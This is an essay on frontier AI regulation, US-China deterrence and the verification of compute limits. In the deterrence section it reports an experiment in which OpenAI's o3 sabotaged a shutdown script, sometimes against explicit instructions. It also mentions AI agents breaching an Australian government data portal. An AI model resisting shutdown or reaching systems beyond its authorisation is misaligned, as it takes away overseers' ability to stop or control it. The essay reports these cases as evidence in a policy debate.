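Anthropic had a reason to prefer judges. The Pentagon banned the company in February and the Commerce Department shut down its models in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI finds Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but concedes that someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers that a president could abuse.

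Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended court approval as a guard against abuse, but said the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. The company promised to reconsider the harm thresholds and look for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on the blog thezvi, answers that when a danger can't be undone, the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards.

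On this point the FRONTIER Act has the better design. A wrongful suspension costs a company weeks of revenue, but a wrongful delay might do far more harm. The time limits and the hearing restrain a hostile official, though a company could still lose 45 days before a judge reviewed the case. The bill would also make its procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to stop a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one issued in June 2026 would be unenforceable if it were based on such a risk.

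### Does 10^26 still mark the frontier?

All of this depends on which models the law covers. A common estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

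Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is above the European threshold of 10^25 but below the threshold of 10^26 in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. The same model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula:

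| Hypothetical model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses every parameter | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Same model, three times the data | 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 trillion parameters, few active | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |

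The last model is five times the size of the others and falls below both thresholds. The formula also leaves out part of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. For this stage, the developer also has to add about two operations per parameter for each token the model generates while practising. The FRONTIER Act counts reinforcement learning and any later fine-tuning towards the total.

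On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He wrote that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high, and he credited most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

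If Kaplan counts operations the way the law does, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not "frontier models" under California law or the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would probably remain a frontier developer, since "most" implies that some of its models met the threshold. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend only frontier models, so the emergency power would not cover the others, however capable they were. The FRONTIER Act makes this worse by letting officials raise the threshold but never lower it. Its drafters seem to have expected that training runs would keep growing and that harmless models would come to exceed the threshold. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 in about two years.

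A threshold in dollars has a similar problem, because the amount of computing needed to reach it will rise as chips get cheaper. The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. If an Nvidia H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed, that sum buys about 7 × 10^25 operations.

Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold to 10^25, as in Europe, and accept that it will cover some models that pose little danger. They could also rely more on the size of the company. Anthropic's framework from June would cover developers of very large models that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Dropping the requirement of a very large model would extend the law to rich companies that train smaller ones.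 A threshold based on what a model can do would be best, but developers have to train a model before anyone can test it. Compute still works as a first filter, provided that officials can raise or lower the threshold.

### Capture, cost and weak penalties

Critics on the right suspect that big developers want regulation because it will hurt smaller rivals. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the lower threshold in Anthropic's draft could cover much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). This objection is hard to reconcile with the FRONTIER Act, whose heavier duties start at $1 billion of AI spending over three years. A $10 million audit would be 1% of that. Delay could cost more than the audit, particularly under a licensing system, and it would hurt small companies most if Congress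 later lowered the thresholds.

Regulatory capture is a more serious worry. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. The FRONTIER Act would give responsibility for AI safety to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business.

Auditors can be captured too, because developers choose and pay them. Bullock argues that without licences, auditors will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Anthropic's draft requires auditors only to register. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) thinks competition can serve the public if the government licenses auditors, since a firm that does shoddy work could lose its licence and its whole business. This depends on officials noticing the shoddy work. If the government assigned auditors to companies, or paid them from a common fee, auditors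 would have even less incentive to please developers.

The penalties in state law are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that California's main duties cover, and a far smaller share for the largest. The European maximum fine of 3% of revenue would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue $300 million. The federal bills are tougher because their fines accrue daily. Defying an order under the Kill Switch Act could cost $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. But even weak disclosure laws make companies put their promises in writing, and if a company breaks them, investors, journalists and anyone who later sues can use those documents as evidence.

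### Federal law and the states

Developers also object to differing state laws. A company trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can set national policy for people who never voted there. Anthropic (2025) preferred federal rules for this reason, but endorsed California's law because Congress was moving too slowly.

Differences between state laws have so far added little to developers' burden. A developer can meet both California's 15-day reporting deadline and New York's 72-hour one by reporting to both states within 72 hours, and much the same safety plan may serve in several states. The burden would grow if states started to require conflicting tests or block models separately.

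The industry prefers pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, which is also the most disputed part of the federal bills. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good as written.

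The FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, though states could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

The pre-emption clause protects anyone who builds an AI model, but the federal duties that would replace those laws apply only to models above 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not require a safety report on a smaller model, and the federal government would not require one either. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below the threshold.

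Cimino defends pre-emption by citing the Atomic Energy Act, which leaves radiation safety to the federal government. The Act supports pre-emption less than this suggests, because the federal government took over reactor safety by licensing every reactor, and in 1983 the Supreme Court still let California refuse new nuclear plants on economic grounds. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Calvin thinks Anthropic's draft fails that test, since it would also stop states from suspending a model to protect their own residents. Cimino has since said the wording will change.

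A federal floor would settle most of this dispute by setting a national minimum for every developer and letting states demand more. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption into such a floor, but Broadband Breakfast found a week later that no bill text had followed. Lieu is also drafting a floor and has said he would reject a ceiling. Under a floor, developers would still face several sets of rules, and they may soon face more. Democrats won both houses of Congress and full control of six more states in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that the states may move faster than Congress.

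## The case for deterrence and national advantage

Some strategists doubt that the United States and China will ever trust each other enough to limit AI by agreement. Some want the United States to stay so far ahead that China cannot threaten it. Others expect each country to deter the other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt.

### Staying ahead

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue for an American lead in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control. In their view, China's leaders favour AI treaties because they intend to cheat. American courts would hold American companies to the rules, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore them. Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China is behind in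 the best models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from anything that slowed its rivals.

Dodge and Hochberg cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. The secret Soviet germ-weapons programme would have been a better example, but the treaty it broke had no inspectors, while New START did. Dodge and Hochberg answer that inspectors would have nothing to count in AI. The same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

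A lead in AI would also help a country set the rules for it. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as an attempt to write rules that favor China. If American companies have the best models and chips, the US government can decide who gets them and on what terms.

The Trump administration talks about AI in much the same way. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" the president wrote the day before he rejected international control of AI at the UN in September 2026. In the speech he promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reported that he also compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent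 called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

A lead in AI does not by itself reduce the danger from the leader's own models. Dodge and Hochberg describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. They conclude that governments must stop such models from spreading, but o3 was an American model in American hands. A lead could give its owner time to fix such problems if the owner were willing to slow down, but Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go "as quickly as possible".

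Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, measures winning by a country's gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By this measure, a country that isn't first to develop advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it manages the risks better.

### Chips as a strategic weapon

Export controls are the main way the United States tries to protect its lead in AI. The best AI chip that Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia is the H200, a second-tier product available only under licence. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted their access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where they had been renting computing power. The rule took effect on the day President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

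Dodge and Hochberg would extend the controls to software, chip designs and skilled workers. They cite estimates that the West's hold on the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. They say an AI model largely wrote the part of the article that contains these estimates.

Denying chips to China also encourages it to make its own. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump acknowledged this after the Shenzhen meeting, but said he wanted to sell China only "older chips". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it builds up its own industry, which is probably many years behind.

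The claims that AI cannot be inspected and that chips can be kept from a rival are in some tension. To enforce export controls, American officials have to know where chips go and who uses them, and a treaty would need much of the same information. But export controls can work fairly well even if some chips are smuggled. If a tenth get through, China still has far fewer than it wants, whereas one hidden project could be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

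### Whether a rival would ever stop

Dodge and Hochberg put the likelihood that a treaty would restrain autocratic governments at "essentially zero". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when this would be true. In its model, each state's choice depends on how far apart the rivals are in the race and on how the harm from an AI catastrophe compares with what the state could gain from racing.

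As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that losing the race harms a state by 1 unit and a catastrophe harms it by 5. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if only its rival races and 15% if both do.

- If the state pauses alone, it loses the race for certain, and its expected cost is 1 + (0.10 × 5) = 1.5.
- If it races too, it has an even chance of losing, and its expected cost is 0.5 + (0.15 × 5) = 1.25.
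- If both pause, neither pays anything.

So the state keeps racing, although it would much prefer that both sides stop. Both would be better off with an agreement if each could verify that the other was complying. If the state thought a catastrophe was more than ten times as bad as losing the race, it would pause even if its rival did not. It would have little reason to want an agreement if it thought a catastrophe was almost impossible.

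Rivalry alone therefore doesn't rule out a treaty. A government's willingness to sign one also depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is, and a president who dismisses the warnings has little reason to make concessions.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect rivalry to continue, but they think it could stop a race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

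Suppose an American company is about to let AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, with no people involved. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion", and it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If the company kept control of the result, the United States might be able to disarm China, perhaps even of its nuclear weapons. If the company lost control, China would suffer along with everyone else.

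China would have a strong reason to stop the project under either outcome. It could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. A government that expects its rival to wreck such a project has less reason to begin one.

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments already have the means and motive for this, but need to make the arrangement more stable. They say governments should tell each other what would provoke an attack, and should build data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people. They also want governments to avoid fortifying their projects and to work towards inspections.

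### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear attack | Dash for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Can the other side see it?** | Satellites and radar detect missile launches within minutes | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| **Is the threat credible?** | A retaliatory strike would almost certainly cause terrible destruction | Sabotage might only delay the project, and could start a war |
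| **Does retaliation survive?** | Yes, above all on submarines | The threat is to strike first, so it has to succeed before the project does |
| **Do both sides know where the line is?** | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Progress is gradual, and governments have not agreed on a line |

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold focuses on how well rivals can see each other's AI progress. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, American spies might mistake this for a dash for superintelligence, and the United States might attack. Or the spies might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model built with much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals.

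Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without a deterrence policy. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it would need inspections to detect.

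The threat of sabotage may not be credible. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Sabotage may also achieve too little. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one made before the damage. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably reached only 11% of those it could have hit. In the war games MIRI describes, both sides routinely sabotaged each other and kept building.

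Another objection is that the threatened punishment is no worse than obeying. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. A determined government might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still be useful if they steered a rival away from the riskiest methods or forced it to spend money on defences. This is reasonable, but it means that MAIM may slow a dash but would not be certain to prevent one.

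Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison over retaliation because MAIM doesn't depend on a second strike. They liken MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. But a country that must stop a rival's project before it succeeds cannot wait long to find out whether an alarm is false, unlike one whose missile submarines will survive an attack. Its rival knows this, and Arnold fears that each side would then feel pressure to strike first. Iran isn't an encouraging precedent either, because it still keeps inspectors out even though it has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

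The disagreement over the line is partly about speed. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at a recursion, which they expect to last months or years before it produces superintelligence. MIRI thinks the recursion could go too fast for anyone to respond. Developers could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. A national blackout would be obvious, though, whereas outsiders might not notice when a laboratory stopped needing human researchers.

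MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could detect these activities more easily, but governments would have to forbid much harmless computing to leave a margin of safety. States would then be using the threat to enforce something close to MIRI's draft treaty.

MAIM is more convincing as an account of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping the peace. It also conflicts with the strategy of staying ahead, because a large American lead would give China a reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

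Other strategists would try to make the leading country less threatening to its rivals, or make those that fall behind less vulnerable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a country close to a decisive advantage could reassure its rivals that it would not use that advantage to dominate them. Hendrycks and Khoja think such promises would not reassure Russia. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to protect its AI industry from disruption and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever builds them first. This strategy depends less on trust, but it only helps if defences can keep up with the weapons.

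### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The rivals have made a few limited agreements. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their written summaries of the meeting, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls both "super intelligence" measures, using the administration's term for all AI. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree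 to set up a new AI safety…* (2026).

When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents reached an understanding about military AI. Bessent described it in two ways on television the next day. He first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could cover every choice of target. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, which might require only one approval at the start. The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

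The published terms of the September agreement do not define an incident or name the officials at each end of the channel. An incident could mean a stolen model, a cyberattack or a market crash, as the investor Stephen Wu pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither government has explained which operations count as major under the Shenzhen agreement, how much a person must do or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not really be making it.

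These agreements still count against the claim that the rivals cannot negotiate at all. Trump rejects global rules, but he made a deal with Xi in the same week that his government tightened the chip controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to talk, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, thinks Beijing got what it wanted from the summits, "which was to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

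### The hotline of 1963

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has urged the United States and China to follow the example of American and Soviet leaders, who began managing shared dangers at the height of the Cold War. One of their early steps was a hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to send, decode and translate. The two governments agreed on the hotline in June 1963, and it was working by the end of August. It used teleprinters, because written messages were less likely to cause misunderstandings than telephone calls.

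The 1963 agreement set up the link for emergencies without defining the term, so the new AI channel could still work without a precise rule for when to use it. But the agreement did specify the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment, and each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The published terms of the AI channel include nothing comparable. A link also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

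Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, gives an example of how the AI channel could help. If AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, as OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government data portal, the country responsible could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. In 1963 each leader could be fairly sure whether his own forces had launched a missile, but a president asked about an AI break-in might first have to ask a private company what its models had done.

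Larger agreements followed the hotline. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, and the NPT and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles came within a decade. The hotline probably did little to cause these agreements. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and the missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments into wanting results. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections.

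## Can limits on AI be verified?

The sharpest disagreement about how to govern AI is over whether inspection can work. MIRI thinks governments could monitor the world's AI chips closely enough to enforce a ban on large training runs, but Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors would have nothing to count. Deterrence also depends on this, because a country can't punish a violation it doesn't detect.

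### Declared and undeclared activity

A verifier has to establish that a state has described its declared activities accurately and has no undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply this to large-scale computing in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors would have to confirm which models, code and data a developer had used, and whether the results met the rules. They would also have to confirm that the known data centres had run nothing else, and that nobody had hidden chips elsewhere.

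The IAEA checks declared nuclear material with accounts, measurements, seals and cameras. Its inspectors can measure a random sample of items instead of every one. Suppose a state has removed plutonium from one in ten containers in a large store. If inspectors measure 22 containers at random, the chance that they miss every tampered one is 0.9^22, or about 10%. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the agency aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection with the most sensitive material.

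Sampling cannot find a plant that is missing from the list, so the IAEA depends mainly on tips from national intelligence services to find one. If the state has accepted the additional protocol, inspectors can then ask to visit the site.

Under their arms control treaties, Washington and Moscow told each other how many missiles and warheads they had deployed and where, and inspectors went to count and measure them. The Soviet SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, so inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Each side also looked for undeclared missiles with satellites and spies. The treaties made this easier by forbidding practices such as jamming satellites or covering mobile missiles with nets.

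Both tasks are harder in biology. At a declared laboratory, inspectors cannot account for all the material as they can with uranium, and the equipment reveals little about its purpose. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An undeclared weapons laboratory has no visible structure like a missile silo to reveal it. The United States objected to the 2001 inspection protocol partly on the grounds that a state could cheat by hiding work in places it did not have to declare, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

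Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles but easier to verify than limits on biological weapons. A cluster of thousands of chips is large, gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity, which makes it easier to detect. But the same chips can train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or analyse spy photographs, and nobody can tell which from outside the building.

### The record of cheating

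Wasil and colleagues studied five agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on arms exports, and found a violation or alleged violation of each. The table combines some of their cases with others from Baker's study.

| Agreement and state | Violation | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Iraq | Secret nuclear plants, while inspectors visited the declared ones | Special inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | Governments created the additional protocol |
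| NPT, Iran | Secret nuclear work | An exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002 | Sanctions, then a 2015 deal that the United States left in 2018 |
| 1987 missile treaty, Russia | A banned missile, according to the United States | American intelligence | The United States left the treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Syria | Use of chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | International investigations | Syria lost its rights as a member in 2021 |
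| Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet Union | A germ-weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff | Defectors in 1989 and 1992 | No penalty under the treaty |

Routine inspections uncovered none of these violations, but they may have prevented others. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a plant under full safeguards. States that cheated built secret plants instead, which takes longer, costs more and involves more people who could reveal the secret. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the NPT, but none obtained them before leaving. North Korea obtained them after it left, and even there the first inspections had shown that the government had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

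Baker also concludes that the strongest inspection systems for nuclear material, missiles and nuclear tests have had no known major failures. This is limited evidence that the systems work, because few states have tried to cheat them and a violation that stayed secret would not appear in the record.

Finding a violation did not guarantee a penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at 12 hours' notice, which the accused state may not refuse, but Russia's vetoes at the UN Security Council protected Syria. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need robust inspections, and that its founders should consider which powers an inspectorate could use without the Council's help.

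### Finding the chips

In 2023 Baker argued that checking large training runs need not be harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed, provided that governments prepared. Governments would need affordable ways to check a chip's work without exposing its owner's secrets, and a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly when they wanted to. American and Soviet inspectors had started with medium-range missiles before their governments let them inspect long-range ones. As of 2026, governments have not set up even a limited system for AI, and the latest research is more cautious about the verification technology.

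A registry could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and reveal any that went missing on the way. This is feasible because few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count only three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. But the registry would miss chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They think a more thorough search might leave around a million unaccounted for. If a tenth of those were gathered in one place and were as good as Nvidia's H100, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

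No international chip registry exists yet, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours tracking chips over trying to find secret data centres. Satellites' limited ability to detect such sites supports that choice.

Governments can already use their satellites, without the other side's permission, to recognise large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or chillers far too big for an ordinary building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The owners of those sites were not trying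 to hide them. A government that was trying might conceal 10,000 chips or, with difficulty, even 100,000.

Electricity records help a little in finding data centres, if the power company provides them. Unlike an office, a data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. A site using 100 kilowatts would also be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

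Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that better methods of training across many small clusters could also let a developer cheat by keeping each cluster within the size limit. Internet providers could look for traffic between the clusters, but a skilled adversary might disguise it.

### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the owner is doing with them. Inspectors who visit can count the chips and check that nobody has rewired them, but they can't see what the chips are computing. Governments could begin such visits as soon as they agreed to them, and constant inspection has precedents. Scher and colleagues point out that American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site.

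To check a declared training run, inspectors could take copies of the model that the developer saved during training, repeat a small part of the run and compare the results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a related method in which inspectors examine records from a sample of chips. By the same arithmetic as for the plutonium containers, if a cheat used 1% of a site's chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 230 chips would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. These methods are still at the research stage. They can expose a false declaration, but repeating the declared work does not show that nothing else ran, and sampling is useless if the owner of the chips can forge the records.

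Security features inside the chips could make the records harder to forge. Some chips can already prove to a cloud customer which software is running. A treaty would need much stronger features, because a government that wanted to cheat would have physical access to the chips and could tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the gap between current features and those a treaty would need substantial but narrowing. China would also have to trust records from chips designed by an American company.

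Inspectors could instead attach their own network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so a hidden run should leave a trace. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a tap that two rivals could both accept. Turning such a design into equipment that withstands a determined attack would still take much work.

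In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found from measurements on Nvidia chips that a power meter alone limits hidden computing only weakly, even though every operation uses energy. The energy an operation takes depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A dishonest operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work, while the total still looks consistent with the declared work alone. Inspectors could set a much tighter limit if they could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions.

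Baker and colleagues think that chip features, network taps or physical sensors could each verify compliance if fully developed, but that cheats could probably evade them until then. Under the cruder approach in MIRI's draft treaty, owners must switch off any chip whose activity inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors check that it stays off. This needs no new technology, but the owner loses any useful work the chip could have done.

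### Asking people

Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews are also available now and can expose any kind of violation, but it is hard to say how often they would. Large secrets should leak quickly if people decide independently whether to talk. If each of 500 people had a 1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that all of them kept quiet that year would be less than 1%. People in a police state do not decide independently, and the Soviet germ-weapons programme, with a hundred times as many staff, ran for 16 years before a defector first revealed its scale.

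Barnett notes that few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without rivals noticing. This safeguard would weaken if AI systems took over much of the research.

Interviews would be most useful for enforcing limits on research, which leaves little physical evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that developers should also submit the code and data from training on large, monitored clusters. A developer might invent a forbidden method in secret but would probably want to use it at full scale on those clusters.

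### How fast a fixed cap loosens

All of these methods become less effective as dangerous models need less computing to train. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this is happening. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. A developer can therefore reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the training compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

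The table applies this to a cap of 10^26 operations. The last column assumes that a violator tries to exceed the cap within a year, using H100s at 40% of their top speed.

| Years from now | A run at the old cap of 10^26 equals a run today of | Cap needed to keep capability at today's limit | H100s needed to exceed the lowered cap in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,300 |
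| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 220 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 37 |

If governments left the cap unchanged, it would be 6 times looser after one year, 36 times after two and 216 times after three. If they kept lowering it, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. A cluster of 8,000 chips is close to the size that satellites can find, while 37 chips fit in five servers. The number of legitimate sites to check would also grow. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The IAEA verifies material at about 1,400 sites, so inspecting the large data centres would be a task of similar size, but inspecting all the small ones would take several inspectorates.

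MIRI's proposed treaty would set a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which about 80 H100s could exceed in a year. Inspectors could not rely on satellites to find so few chips, so from the first day they would need a nearly complete account of the world's AI chips, including those sold before the treaty.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates run from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because the Llama families give different values of k. Barnett cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year. After three years, a fixed cap would be 27 times looser at the low end of that range and 216,000 times looser at the high end. There is a similar dispute in nuclear inspection, where critics say a bomb needs only a half to an eighth of the material that the IAEA assumes, but the amount a bomb needs does not change every year.

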